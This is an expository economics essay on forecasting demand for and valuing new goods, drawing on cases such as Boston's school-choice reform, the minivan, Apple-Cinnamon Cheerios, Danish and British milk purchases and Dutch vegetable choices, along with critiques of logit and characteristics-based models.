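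The rule did well in K2 partly because its wrong assumption about families' choices happened to offset the wrong forecast of who would apply. With correct information about applicants, its error on access to highly rated schools rose from 13 to 22 points. Errors also cancelled out in Train's original comparison, where the model predicted the combined share of the four public transport options other than walking to BART almost exactly, but not the share of each one. A single correct total is therefore weak evidence for a demand model, and the separate predictions that make it up are more informative.

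### Why were the forecasts of applicants wrong?

The forecasts required estimates of how many children would apply from each neighbourhood and what those children would be like. Pathak and Shi had no model of why families use public schools, so they extended trends from earlier years. They went wrong in three ways. Far more children moved up from K1 to K2 as continuing pupils than predicted, partly because Pathak and Shi had misunderstood how the city assigned programmes to such pupils. Fewer new families applied, even though the number had been rising. The city also changed its English test, which reduced the share of K2 children who qualified for language programmes. A separate office made the change, and Pathak and Shi think they could hardly have foreseen it.

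Pathak and Shi also tested how much these errors mattered by combining the choices families really made in 2014 with the mistaken forecasts of how many children would apply. The error for K1 children without places was still 22, the same as in the original logit forecast. Similarly, a company launching a laptop may know exactly how its customers weigh price against battery life and still order the wrong number because it has misjudged how many people will be shopping for one.

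The families' preferences proved much easier to predict than the number of families. Pathak and Shi re-estimated the logit model using the choices made after the reform. If preferences had changed, the new estimates should have given noticeably better predictions. For access to highly rated schools, the new estimates gave errors of 7 points in K1 and 13 in K2, slightly worse than the 5 and 12 from the old estimates. Predictions of the other outcomes hardly changed. This is good evidence for the assumption of stable tastes, which Hicks had to make without testing it.

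The result is more impressive because the city had also introduced a website that showed families a list and a map with each school's official rating, which earlier brochures had not done. This could have made families care more about ratings. However, the share of families who put a top-rated school first was no higher than the logit model predicted in K1, and only a few percentage points higher in K2. The simple rule predicted that more than half would choose such a school first, but fewer than 35 percent did.

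### Predicting individuals and predicting totals

The logit model was much less successful at predicting what a particular family would do:

| Error in predicting first choices | Random guess | Simple rule | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families whose first choice the model got wrong, K1 | 93% | 59% | 54% |
| Families whose first choice the model got wrong, K2 | 93% | 33% | 32% |
| Share of first choices assigned to the wrong school within a neighbourhood, K1 | 47% | 41% | 20% |
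| Share of first choices assigned to the wrong school within a neighbourhood, K2 | 45% | 22% | 15% |

The logit model was barely better than the rule at predicting individual families' choices. K2 choices were easier for both to predict because many children were already at a school and wanted to stay. The logit model's advantage was in predicting how many families in each neighbourhood would choose each school. The rule predicts that all similar families will choose the same school, whereas the logit model predicts a mix of choices because it allows for tastes that the characteristics do not explain. In K1, the rule predicted the distribution of families' top two choices slightly worse than random guessing did.

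Estimating the model from the 2014 choices themselves only reduced the share of wrong first choices in K1 from 54 to 49 percent. Changes in taste since 2013 can therefore explain little of the error. The rest comes from the form of the model or from preferences that its characteristics do not capture. These individual errors matter less to a seller that only needs to forecast total demand, provided they average out.

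In Boston, the logit model with random coefficients had nearly the same errors as the ordinary logit model on every measure, although it can avoid the red bus problem. Pathak and Shi suggest that their detailed information about each family left little for random coefficients to add. Where a family lives already explains much of why it prefers one group of nearby schools to another. Researchers who have only national sales figures lack such detail about individual buyers.

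Both models' forecast ranges were also too narrow. They should have contained the actual result 95 percent of the time, but for access to highly rated schools in K2, the logit model's range did so in only 36 percent of neighbourhoods. When the model used the actual applicants, the figure rose to 79 percent. Pathak and Shi had expected this problem, because it also occurred when they used data from 2012 to predict choices in 2013, before the reform. The ranges accounted for uncertainty about the weights and individual tastes, but not for the possibility that the model itself was wrong.

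### Were the forecasts good enough to choose a policy?

A forecast with large errors can still be useful if it ranks the available options correctly. Pathak and Shi asked how often forecast errors would have reversed a comparison between two of the plans Boston had considered. Because they had no actual results for plans the city never introduced, they used predictions from a logit model fitted to the new choices and applied to the actual applicants.

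The logit model reversed 5 percent of comparisons when it used the old estimates of preferences with the actual applicants, and 16 percent when it used those estimates with applicants from the year before the reform. The simple rule reversed 32 percent with the same earlier applicants, and a random ranking would reverse half. These figures probably make the logit model look more accurate than it is, since the standard of comparison was itself a logit model.

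Even 16 percent could matter to a particular neighbourhood. With the old model and old applicants, K1 children in Allston-Brighton had a 96 percent chance of a highly rated school under the plan Boston adopted, and only two of the other seven plans did better. With updated preferences and applicants, the chance fell to 78 percent, mostly because of the change in applicants, and only the previous three-zone system did worse. Pathak and Shi acknowledge that the city might have chosen a different plan if it had known who would apply.

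The success of the preference estimates is also better evidence about what people choose when they lose options than about how they value new ones. Although the reform was large, it mostly removed schools from families' lists. Under the new plan, 93 percent of first choices in K1 and 95 percent in K2 were schools that the same family could have chosen under the old one.

When a school became available to a new family, the forecasters knew more about it than Train had known about BART. Their models included a constant for each of about 75 schools, covering safety, reputation, buildings and teacher quality. They had estimated these constants from the choices of families who could already apply, and the constants still applied when a school was added to another family's list. A newly built school would have had no constant, so the forecasters would have had to use the constant from a similar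 school, as Train used one from the bus for BART.

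## How much of a new good's value do its measured characteristics explain?

Researchers could check the BART and Boston forecasts against what people later chose. They can't check estimates of how much buyers gain from a new product this way, because nobody observes how much money those buyers would have needed to be as well off without it. Economists calculate this amount, called the compensating variation, from a demand model, and different models of the same market can produce very different estimates. Petrin (2002), in *Quantifying the Benefits of New Products*, estimated four models of American vehicle sales to measure what buyers gained from the minivan.

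### Four values for one minivan

The minivan mainly offered a new mix of familiar characteristics to people who might otherwise have bought a station wagon. In the early 1970s, designers at Ford proposed a box-shaped family vehicle that gained interior space from height rather than length. Front-wheel drive allowed a lower floor, which made the vehicle easier to get into. Ford's managers feared it would take sales from their station wagons and gave it little support. Chrysler launched a minivan in 1984 and sold 170,000 in the first year. Between 1983 and 1993, station wagons fell from 10 percent of new vehicle sales to 3 percent, while minivans rose from nothing to 10 percent.

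Petrin described each vehicle by its acceleration, size, fuel economy, front-wheel drive and air conditioning, and by whether it was a minivan, station wagon, sport-utility vehicle or full-size van. The first of four models was an ordinary logit. The second corrected for the higher prices that sellers charge for vehicles with high unobserved quality. The third added random coefficients, and the fourth also used a household survey. The table gives the results for people who bought a minivan in 1984, when the average minivan price was $8,722. All amounts are in 1982–84 dollars.

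| | Logit | Logit, corrected | Random coefficients | Random coefficients and survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average compensating variation | $13,652 | $7,414 | $3,171 | $1,247 |
| Median | $9,573 | $5,130 | $1,217 | $783 |
| Part of the average from characteristics | −$81,469 | −$44,249 | −$820 | $851 |
| Part from product-specific taste | $95,121 | $51,663 | $3,991 | $396 |
| Predicted average income of buyers | $23,728 | $23,728 | $99,018 | $36,091 |

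Both parts are differences between the minivan and each buyer's second choice. In the corrected logit model, the average buyer values the second choice's characteristics at $44,249 more than the minivan's, but has a product-specific taste for the minivan worth $51,663 more than their taste for the second choice.

The totals from the two logit models are also hard to believe. Adding them to the price implies that the average buyer would have paid $22,374 or $16,136 for a minivan, although many other vehicles cost far less. Petrin considers it unlikely that a profit-seeking firm would have charged such buyers only $8,722. If the models were right about buyers, the prices firms charged would also imply negative production costs for 74 percent of vehicles in the first model and 23 percent in the second.

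These totals depend very little on the minivan itself. In an ordinary logit model, the average buyer of any product with a small market share would lose about one point of utility if the product disappeared. That buyer's compensating variation is therefore the dollar value of one point, or 1 divided by the weight on a dollar. With the weights from the laptop example, this would be about $100 for any laptop with few buyers. Petrin's correction made buyers appear almost twice as sensitive to price, so a point was worth about half as many dollars and the estimated benefit of the minivan fell by almost half.

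Measured in points, the two logit models give the same split, about minus six for characteristics and plus seven for product-specific taste. Most households buy no new vehicle in a given year. The logit model treats minivan buyers as typical households except for their product-specific tastes, so it predicts that without the minivan, most of them would have bought no new vehicle. Because very few households bought a minivan, the model scores the minivan's characteristics far below buying nothing, and it attributes the purchases that did occur to extreme product-specific tastes.

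Random coefficients reduce this problem because they allow minivan buyers to be people who like roomy vehicles. But the third model was estimated with too little information about how tastes vary. Only six of its 24 demand estimates were larger than their standard errors, and none of those six concerned family vehicles. It also predicted that minivan buyers earned $99,018 on average, whereas the average in the survey was $39,476. People with high incomes mind spending money less, so in the model it took more dollars to compensate them for the same loss.

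### What did the survey add?

The survey recorded 2,660 purchases of new vehicles, including only 120 minivans. Petrin chose estimates that matched certain averages from the survey as closely as possible, rather than fitting each purchase individually. These averages were how often households at three income levels bought a new vehicle, and the average family size and age of people who bought each kind of family vehicle. Minivan buyers' households averaged 3.86 people, compared with 2.87 for all buyers of new vehicles.

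These averages help to identify each buyer's next-best choice. If large families buy minivans for the space, many would otherwise have chosen another roomy vehicle and would need only modest compensation for the switch. With the survey, 21 of the 24 estimates were larger than their standard errors. The predicted income of minivan buyers came within about $3,400 of the survey figure, although Petrin had not directly required the model to match it.

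The estimated total benefit depends heavily on the choice of model. For 170,000 buyers, a gain of $7,414 each comes to about $1.26 billion, and a gain of $1,247 each to about $212 million. In the fourth model, people who bought other vehicles in 1984 also gained $157 million, because competition from the minivan lowered many prices. By 1988, consumers' total gain had reached $2.8 billion, four times the $700 million that Chrysler reportedly spent on development.

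In the fourth model, characteristics account for $851 of the $1,247, or 68 percent. This amount includes more than the value of what a manufacturer could measure on a prototype, because Petrin's formula also counts unobserved quality here and the list of characteristics includes being a minivan. The weight on being a minivan can absorb any appeal of minivans not explained by their size, acceleration and other measurements.

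All four models were also estimated partly from sales made after the launch. The sales data cover 1981 to 1993, and the survey covers 1987 to 1992. A forecaster in 1983 could have measured the minivan's size, but could not have estimated its unobserved quality or the weight buyers would give to a vehicle being a minivan. The fourth model plausibly explains why people valued the minivan after they had started buying it, but does not show that a similar model could have predicted that value.

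### Why do more products seem to make people so much better off?

Suppose ten firms sell laptops with identical characteristics, quality and prices. A logit model still includes an independent taste for each of the ten laptops for every person. If the weight on price is 0.01 per dollar, having all ten to choose from is worth about $230 more to the average buyer than having only one. A choice of a hundred is worth about $460 more than having only one, and a choice of a thousand about $690 more. The total gain grows without limit as laptops are added, although each one adds less than the one before.

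Bajari and Benkard (2003), in *Discrete Choice Models as Structural Models of Demand*, proved that this problem arises whenever product-specific tastes have no upper limit and new products keep bringing sufficiently independent tastes, not only in the logit formula. A buyer's highest random taste draw keeps rising as products are added, while the value of a product's measured characteristics stays within a fixed range. The share of the buyer's utility that comes from measured characteristics therefore falls towards zero, and the money needed to compensate the buyer for losing the whole category grows without limit.

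The proof also covers models with random coefficients. Replacing the Gumbel distribution with the normal one helps partly, because extreme values are rarer under the normal. As products are added, the gap between a person's best and second-best products shrinks toward zero, so losing any single product matters less and less. Losing all of them would still require unlimited compensation.

Another consequence is that, with enough products, everybody buys one. Bajari and Benkard point out that a person with no mobile phone service at home should not buy a phone, no matter how many models are on sale. A researcher can fit the number of people who buy nothing by giving every product a lower score. But the scores then depend on how many products were on sale when the researcher collected the data, which defeats the purpose of estimating stable tastes and applying them when another product arrives.

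A simulation by Berry and Pakes shows that the error in a welfare estimate can still be small. In their simulated market, the number of products grew from 75 to 125 over three years while quality improved and prices fell. Consumers had no product-specific tastes, and their true gain was $266 per person. A model that wrongly included such tastes estimated the gain at $259, even though it was badly wrong about how buyers would respond to price changes. Fitting the model to each product's sales lowered its estimates of the products' quality, which offset the extra value from product-specific tastes. Before a new product launches, a forecaster has no sales data that would require this adjustment.

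### Remedies and their costs

Ackerberg and Rysman (2002) mainly criticize ordinary models in *Unobserved Product Differentiation in Discrete Choice Models* for not accounting for crowding. If shops are spread evenly along a one-mile street, with one at each end, increasing their number from two to five cuts the average distance across all pairs of shops from a mile to half a mile. In a logit model, by contrast, the average difference between a person's product-specific tastes for two products stays the same however many products there are.

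They propose two ways to estimate from the data how much crowding occurs. One lowers every product's score as the number of products rises, which would make sense if new brands pushed old ones off the shelves and made them harder to find. The other reduces the spread of product-specific tastes in markets with more products, on the idea that later products differ from their rivals in ways people care less about. Bajari and Benkard cite a study of telephone directories in which the best number of directories for a market was more than ten under the logit model and five under a more flexible model with such an adjustment.

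To estimate crowding, a researcher needs data from markets with different numbers of products and must decide what counts as one product. Ackerberg and Rysman point out that the versions of a BMW 3 Series could be one choice or several. Economists who use the estimate to value a new good must also assume that it will crowd the market as much as earlier launches did. That assumption is reasonable for another breakfast cereal but doubtful for a product that people buy because nothing like it exists.

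The pure characteristics model, which has no product-specific tastes, puts a limit on the total benefit of variety but takes longer to compute. In Berry and Pakes's simulations with few products, their most accurate method took roughly ten times as long as an approximation that kept a small product-specific taste.

Removing these tastes can also make buyers appear too sensitive to price. In a pure characteristics model, a person who passes over a slightly better and cheaper computer must prefer the one they chose, though in reality they may never have heard of the better one. Bajari and Benkard found that assuming buyers knew about every product produced implausibly high price sensitivity. A random term can account for this ignorance, but economists should then not count the whole term as a benefit, because part of it may not reflect enjoyment of the product.

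Ackerberg and Rysman raise a different objection, which matters more for unforeseen goods. The pure characteristics model has only one unobserved dimension, so it does not allow a new product to differ from its rivals in a new way that the measured characteristics miss. The model may therefore underestimate the value of products that do differ in this way.

### Valuing a cereal without characteristics

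Hausman avoided these choices by leaving characteristics out. His chapter estimated that the reservation price of Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, which General Mills launched in 1989, was about twice the actual price. He could think of almost no characteristics that would describe the cereal, except perhaps the amount of apple and cinnamon. An earlier attempt to model choices among French champagnes had found no significant effect of bubble content. Hausman instead considered two products similar if many buyers switch to one when the price of the other rises.

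To measure these responses, Hausman used weekly supermarket sales in seven American cities from January 1990 to August 1992. He first modeled total spending on cereal, then how it was divided among adult, child and family cereals, and finally how spending in each group was divided among brands. Within the family group, each brand's sales can respond differently to the price of every other brand. This avoids the red bus problem inside the group, but the researcher has to choose the groups. Hausman used divisions common among marketing analysts, and a statistical test did not reject them.

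The estimated reservation price was $7.14 a pound, compared with an average price of $3.48. The gain to consumers was $78.1 million a year, or about 31 cents per American. Prices in the data varied by around 50 percent but never reached $7.14. For a more cautious estimate, Hausman extended a straight line from the demand curve at the average price, which gave a reservation price of $5.55 to $5.94. With a constant-elasticity curve, the gain was about three times the main estimate.

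Hausman also considered how the launch might affect other prices. When General Mills raises the price of Honey-Nut Cheerios, some customers who stop buying it now switch to General Mills' own new brand, so the company can charge more. Hausman calculated a rise of about 8 cents a pound for Honey-Nut Cheerios and 1 cent for the original Cheerios, which reduced the annual gain to $66.8 million.

### The dispute over the cereal estimate

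In a comment printed with Hausman's chapter, Timothy Bresnahan asked how a cereal so similar to existing ones could be worth so much. He accepted the groups of cereals and the flexible model, but not Hausman's method of separating the effect of price on sales from the effect of popularity on price.

Hausman had used prices in other cities for this purpose. If the price of a cereal rose in Boston and Chicago at the same time, he attributed the shared rise to production costs and used it to measure how sales respond to price. This works only if changes in a brand's popularity are local. Bresnahan objected that national advertising, fads and the gradual acceptance of a new brand all affect many cities at once. Suppose a television campaign makes a cereal more popular everywhere, and shops sell as much at $3.70 as they used to at $3.50. An economist who attributes the price increase to costs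 will conclude that buyers do not care about price, and will overestimate how much buyers would pay before giving up the cereal.

Hausman's chapter contains a partial answer. Supermarkets may set prices in advance and not adjust them to demand in a particular week, in which case popularity would not affect price. Bresnahan replied that supermarkets probably know about national campaigns before they set their prices. Hausman also noted that the same technique had found much greater price sensitivity for beer, so it did not always make buyers look insensitive to price. The beer results do not settle the matter, because the size of the error could differ between products.

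Hausman's straight line guards against a mistaken curve at high prices, but it has the same problem because it starts from the same estimated response to price. If buyers were twice as sensitive to price as estimated, the gain under a straight line would be half as large. Bresnahan showed the direction of the likely error but not its size, so $78.1 million may be slightly or much too high.

Hausman also assumed that rivals such as Kellogg would keep their prices fixed after the launch, whereas Bresnahan expected them to cut prices. Bresnahan argued that even General Mills might not raise its own prices, because the new brand takes sales from its older brands and so leaves it less to gain from charging more for them. In a simple case with linear demand and a two-product firm, this exactly cancels the effect that Hausman emphasised. Hausman's data began after the launch, so they could not show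 what happened to prices when the cereal arrived.

### The same juice, with a sixfold difference

Diewert and Feenstra later compared two methods that value new goods without using their characteristics. They used sales of 19 frozen juice products in one shop, two of which first appeared in the ninth month. They estimated the gain from the two new products at 0.83 percent of consumers' utility from frozen juice with a constant-elasticity model, and at 0.13 percent with a more flexible model in which each product has a finite reservation price. The two estimates' ranges of statistical uncertainty did not overlap.

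The constant-elasticity curve's long tail at high prices roughly doubles the gain, which explains only part of this sixfold difference. The remaining factor of about three arises because buyers respond more strongly to price in the flexible model's estimates. The constant-elasticity model uses a single number for how readily people switch between any two juices, so it cannot allow for a new juice being an especially close substitute for an old one. Hausman pointed out that this model shares the logit property of independence from irrelevant alternatives. A model without characteristics or product-specific tastes can therefore still overvalue variety for much the same reason.

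The flexible model is harder to estimate. In its full form, it needs 190 numbers to describe how 19 products relate to each other, and Diewert and Feenstra had to restrict these to get usable results. They think statistical agencies could apply the constant-elasticity method in practice, but that the flexible one would be much more difficult. An agency that wants a routine correction for new goods may therefore have to accept one that is several times too large.

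### Which assumptions does each method need?

Demand models with and without product characteristics both have to estimate demand at prices that few or no sellers have charged. According to Berry and Pakes, a model with characteristics has slightly more evidence to use, because it can draw on data from more expensive products with similar characteristics. A model without them has to extrapolate each product's demand curve from that product's own prices.

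| Method | Assumption about how products differ | Assumption used to measure price sensitivity | Can it value a good before launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random coefficients with product-specific taste | Every product has its own independent appeal, besides its characteristics | Unobserved quality is unrelated to the listed characteristics | Yes, with a guess at unobserved quality |
| Pure characteristics | The list and one shared unobserved quality cover everything people value | Usually the same | Yes, with the same guess |
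| Hausman's reservation price | The analyst has grouped the brands correctly | Changes in a brand's popularity are local to each city | No |

The assumptions about price sensitivity can be changed. *Estimating Demand with Recentered Instruments* (Borusyak, Caceres Bravo and Hull, 2025) presents a way to estimate flexible demand models without assuming that product characteristics are unrelated to unobserved quality. The method relies on changes in supply that are unrelated to demand, such as a shock to production costs, and places no restrictions on which products firms choose to launch. Better measurement of price sensitivity would address Bresnahan's main criticism.

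Hausman's method can value a good already on sale without identifying why people like it. Purchases of the cereal reflect its taste, its packaging and anything else that matters to buyers. Before a launch there are no purchases, so a manufacturer has to use characteristics.

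## Do people's purchases fit stable preferences over characteristics?

A manufacturer that values a new product by its characteristics assumes that buyers have stable preferences over those characteristics. The demand models that economists fit to people's choices of cars and train journeys cannot test this assumption separately, because each model also uses a particular formula for utility and a poor fit might come from the formula. A revealed preference test checks, without specifying a formula, whether any stable preferences of a given kind could have produced a person's purchases.

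### Two goods and two weeks

Polisson illustrates the test with two goods, which could be tea and coffee. In the first week, a packet of tea costs $7 and a packet of coffee costs $6. In the second week, the prices are swapped. A shopper spends $84 each week.

Suppose the shopper buys 12 packets of tea in the first week and 12 packets of coffee in the second. Each week, 12 packets of the other drink would have cost only $72, so the shopper apparently prefers the tea in the first week and the coffee in the second. No stable preferences could produce both choices. A shopper who instead bought 14 packets of whichever drink was cheaper would pass the test.

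With more goods and more weeks, a contradiction can involve several choices, such as tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a person's purchases contain no such contradiction, some stable utility function fits them all.

However, passing the test may be weak evidence of stable preferences. In this example, a shopper fails only by spending more than 7/13 of the money on tea when it is expensive and less than 6/13 when it is cheap. Someone who divided the money at random each week would fail just 21.3 percent of the time. If the budget had risen to $200 in the second week, no pair of choices could have failed, because the shopper could have afforded more of everything.

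### What do preferences over characteristics add?

Blow, Browning and Crawford (2005), in *Revealed preference analysis of characteristics models*, worked out the stricter conditions that purchases must meet to fit stable preferences over a given list of characteristics. For each month, there must be a set of implicit prices for the characteristics such that:

- every good the household bought cost exactly as much as its characteristics were worth;
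- every good it did not buy cost at least as much as its characteristics were worth;
- the household's monthly totals of characteristics, valued at the implicit prices, pass the ordinary test.

The implicit prices can change from month to month, and some can be negative.

Danish milk shows how a household's purchases could contradict the characteristics model. Whole milk contains 3.5 percent fat, semi-skimmed 1.5 percent and skimmed 0.1 percent. In the data that Blow and colleagues used, the average prices of the conventional kinds were 6.11, 5.34 and 5.09 kroner a litre. If a household buys both whole and skimmed milk at these prices, each percentage point of fat must be worth 0.30 kroner a litre to it. Semi-skimmed milk is then worth 5.51 kroner a litre but costs only 5.34, so the household could have had the same amounts of milk and fat for less money by buying some. A single month's purchases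 can therefore refute the characteristics model, whereas the test for preferences over goods needs at least two months.

The saving in this example is at most about 3 percent, and few shoppers would notice it. Such a household counts as a failure in a pass rate, just like one that chooses at random.

### Milk in Denmark and Britain

Blow and colleagues applied both tests to 2,500 Danish households that scanned their shopping at home in 1999 and 2000. The tests covered six kinds of milk, three conventional and three organic, and used three characteristics: fat, whether the milk was organic, and "milkiness", meaning the water, calcium and vitamins common to all milk.

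The scanners recorded prices only for the milk a household bought, so the researchers handled the missing prices in two ways. In the lenient version, a missing price could take any value that helped the household pass the test. In the stricter version, they used the median price that other households in the region paid that month.

Polisson ran similar tests on a year of purchases, starting in November 2006, by 5,648 British couples with children. The study covered whole, semi-skimmed and skimmed milk, with milkiness and fat as the only characteristics.

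| Households | Missing prices | Fit preferences over goods | Fit preferences over characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | left open | 94% | 76% |
| Danish | filled in | 71% | 60% |
| British | left open | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| British | filled in | 90.0% | 52.0% |

The last column cannot exceed the one before it, because Lancaster's model is a special case of the goods model. Among Danish households that fitted stable preferences over goods, more than four in five also fitted preferences over just three characteristics. In Britain, with prices filled in, the proportion was below three in five.

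For 1,385 Danish households, Blow and colleagues could calculate exact values for at least some characteristics. On average, the milkiness of a litre of milk was worth 5.10 kroner, each percentage point of fat 0.43 and organic production 0.99. A dairy could use these averages to value a milk that nobody sells. For example, a litre of organic milk with 2.5 percent fat would be worth about 7.17 kroner. But the averages leave out households that bought only one kind of milk, and tastes varied widely. Nearly 17 percent of the values for organic production were negative.

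Lancaster's explanation, that tastes differ within a household, implies that larger households should fail more often to fit stable preferences over characteristics. The evidence on this is mixed. People living alone were more likely to fit such preferences in the lenient Danish test, but in Britain larger households were more likely to fit them. In the Danish data, household size, age and other recorded facts together explained at most about 4 percent of the variation in who passed.

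If a household passes the goods test but fails the characteristics test, researchers can always make its purchases fit the characteristics model by adding unlisted characteristics. Blow and colleagues show that if the household buys every good in every period, and there are many periods, this generally takes as many characteristics as there are goods, so the model no longer simplifies anything. They make the same criticism of models that give each product its own constant, or an unobserved quality that changes every period. Such models can match existing sales closely even if the listed characteristics are wrong.

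### Rewarding a model for what it rules out

A pass rate alone favours permissive models, since a model that allowed every purchase would have a pass rate of 100 percent. Polisson therefore used a score that the economist Reinhard Selten had proposed in 1991:

score = share of households that pass − share of possible purchases that the model allows

The possible purchases are all those that would have cost the household the same amount at the same prices. A model scores zero if it allows all of them, or if households pass it no more often than random shoppers would.

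With missing prices filled in, 90 percent of households passed the test of the goods model, but the model allowed 85.7 percent of possible purchases, so its score was 0.900 − 0.857 = 0.043. Only 52 percent passed the test of the characteristics model, but that model allowed almost none of the possible purchases, so its score was 0.520 − 0.000 = 0.520. By this measure, the characteristics model was far more successful.

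The model's advantage comes from Lancaster's limit on how many kinds a person should buy, which here is normally two. A random division of the money among three kinds of milk almost always includes some of each, so the model rules out almost every random purchase. Real households often buy only one or two kinds. They may do so from habit or because the fridge is small, but it still counts as a successful prediction for the model.

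Polisson tried two ways of reducing this credit. One allowed only whole pints, so that a random purchase would sometimes leave out a kind of milk. The other considered only the kinds that the household had actually bought that month, with missing prices left open:

| Possible purchases | Allowed by goods model | Allowed by characteristics model | Goods score | Characteristics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
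| Any amounts | 85.7% | 0.0% | 0.043 | 0.520 |
| Whole pints | 74.3% | 13.4% | 0.157 | 0.386 |
| Only the kinds bought that month | 94.8% | 86.1% | 0.029 | 0.022 |

In the last row, the characteristics model scores 0.007 lower than the goods model. Polisson concluded that the characteristics model's better fit came entirely from having fewer dimensions, not from describing milk by its fat content.

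One household in the study bought four pints of semi-skimmed milk in each of three months and no other milk, and it passed both tests. In whole pints, the characteristics model scored 0.898 for this household and the goods model 0.398, although the household had only repeated the same purchase. When Polisson considered only the kinds of milk a household bought, a household like this had just one possible purchase each month, and both models scored zero.

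This last comparison may understate how well the characteristics model performs. It treats every milk that a household did not buy as infinitely expensive, although a finite price would sometimes have been enough to explain the choice. Polisson therefore regards −0.007 as a lower limit on the difference. The two models also tied for 85 percent of households, which left little information for comparing them. The result is better described as inconclusive about fat content than as evidence against it.

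### Would any short list do as well?

In a 2012 revision of the study, Polisson notes that other ways of reducing the number of dimensions might have fitted the purchases at least as well. Suppose the darkness of a milk bottle's cap were exactly proportional to the milk's fat content. A model that used cap colour in place of fat would then fit exactly the same households.

If a new milk had little fat and a dark cap, one of the two models would value it like skimmed milk and the other like whole milk, and no amount of data on the old kinds could show which was right. A short list of properties that summarises past purchases well is therefore not enough to value a new good. The list must also include the properties people care about, or others that will stay correlated with those.

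Milk is also an easy case, because its fat content is on the label, the fat in two bottles adds up, and households buy it often enough to learn what they like. Even so, both studies had to assume that people's taste for fat in milk does not depend on how much butter and cheese they eat. Neither study included a new kind of milk, so they tested whether suitable preferences exist, but not whether those preferences would correctly predict demand for something new.

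### Fifteen vegetables

A household can pass a revealed preference test even if nobody could have predicted its purchases. *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model* (Wierenga, 1984) describes a more demanding test. In 1978, a market research agency asked Dutch housewives to spend an imaginary 15 guilders on a week's vegetables for a family of four, choosing from 15 kinds at realistic prices.

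Three characteristics summarised the women's ratings of the vegetables: distinction (expensive and festive), energy, and vitamins and iron. A fourth was whether the woman liked the vegetable's taste. Wierenga estimated a utility function for each woman from her choices between pairs of vegetables, and used it to predict what she would buy for the week. The table compares these predictions with what 150 women chose. Errors are in the units in which people usually buy each vegetable, such as a kilogram of endive or a head of lettuce.

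| Model | Kinds of vegetable bought | Correlation with actual quantities | Average error per vegetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristics, more is always better | 1.00 | 0.35 | 2.26 |
| Characteristics, with ideal amounts | 1.96 | 0.29 | 1.85 |
| Characteristics plus a desire for variety | 8.00 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Equal spending on every vegetable she likes | 10.43 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Actual choices | 8.49 | – | – |

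With four characteristics, Lancaster's model allows at most four kinds of vegetable, but the women bought more than eight. Adding a desire for variety brought the predictions much closer to their purchases, but Wierenga had chosen the weight on variety to match the number of kinds bought. Variety then made up about three quarters of utility, and characteristics the rest. The rule of equal spending still predicted quantities better, although it overestimated the number of kinds. The models that Wierenga retested on another 150 women gave almost the same results.

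Characteristics had some bearing on what the women chose. Wierenga used each woman's utility function to rank the baskets that all 150 women had chosen. Under the simpler formula, an average of 51.5 baskets ranked above the woman's own, compared with about 74.5 if the function had contained no information.

The method may explain some of the failure. The women had compared single vegetables, and Wierenga applied those preferences to a whole week of meals. The scales for the perceived characteristics also had no natural zero, so an amount of "distinction" per kilogram was partly arbitrary. Measured amounts of iron, vitamin A and protein avoided this problem but did not improve the predictions.

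The women also had almost no idea which vegetables contained vitamin C, though they considered it the most important nutrient in vegetables. They seemed to think of a vegetable as either good or bad for vitamins and iron in general. Lancaster's assumption that everyone sees the same consumption technology therefore failed for a property these women said they cared about.

Wierenga suggests that characteristics may matter more when people make a single large purchase. Somebody who eats a vegetable with little vitamin C today can make up for it tomorrow, but the buyer of a car has to live with its size for years. If Wierenga is right, the results for vegetables are a poor guide to cars or railways. Even for food, the best rule in the table would be hard to apply to something new, because it relies on whether each woman likes the taste of each vegetable, which she could not report for a vegetable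 she had never eaten.

### Limits on the value of a new good

Revealed preference can also put a lower limit on a new good's reservation price. *A revealed preference method for valuing new goods* (Blow and Crawford, 1996) calculates this limit without assuming a formula for utility.

Suppose juice costs $2 a bottle and a shopper spends $20 on ten bottles. A new drink then arrives at $2, while the price of juice falls to $1. The shopper now spends $15 on three bottles of juice and six of the new drink. The shopper could still have bought ten bottles of juice for $10, so they prefer the new basket to the old one. Before the launch, the three bottles of juice would have cost $6, leaving $14 of the $20 for the six new drinks. If the new drink had then cost less than $2.33 ($14 ÷ 6), the shopper could have bought the preferred basket and had money left over. The shopper's reservation price for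 the new drink before the launch must therefore have been at least $2.33.

These purchases put no upper limit on the reservation price, since $5 and $500 would fit them equally well. In Lancaster's model, the cost of a mixture of old goods with the same characteristics can serve as an upper limit.

Blow and Crawford's method, like Hicks's, requires stable tastes and data on purchases of the new good, so it can correct a price index but cannot forecast the outcome of a launch. Blow and Crawford used it in 2002 to include the UK National Lottery in measures of inflation, and *Valuing a new good* (Blow and Crawford, 2005) applies it to consumer panel data.

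*Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program* (Banzhaf 2026) connects these limits with the pure characteristics model, in which people have no product-specific tastes. Its method calculates a range of values for an option from people's choices, and the range is wider when those choices contain less information. If the choices pass the revealed preference test, the range follows from a pure characteristics model. If they fail, the method searches for the smallest departures from consistency that would explain them. For the inconsistent buyer of tea and coffee, who spent $84 when $72 would have bought the other basket, the departure is about 14 percent of spending. Banzhaf applied the method to survey data on ecological improvements.

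## What happens when the list of characteristics is wrong or too short?

Revealed preference tests and demand models both start with a researcher's list of characteristics. A faulty list can fit past purchases very well. For example, a list for milk could include cap colour instead of fat content and still fit if each colour had always matched a particular fat content. The fault may only appear when a new product combines characteristics in a way that no old one did.

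### Characteristics that always occur together

Suppose shops sell laptops with 12-, 14- and 16-inch screens, which weigh 1, 1.5 and 2 kilograms. Each extra inch of screen comes with an extra quarter of a kilogram, and buyers will pay $20 more for the two together. Sales figures cannot show how much of the $20 is due to the screen, because no laptop has a larger screen without the extra weight. All three of these explanations fit:

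| Value of an extra inch | Value of an extra kilogram | Value of an inch plus a quarter of a kilogram | Gain from making the 16-inch laptop 1 kilogram lighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0 | $20 | $0 |
| $50 | −$120 | $20 | $120 |
| $100 | −$320 | $20 | $320 |

A firm now works out how to make a 16-inch laptop that weighs only 1 kilogram. Buyers might pay nothing extra for it, or $320 extra, and more sales data from the old laptops would not narrow that range. An economist who leaves weight off the list gets the forecast in the top row and sees no sign that anything is missing.

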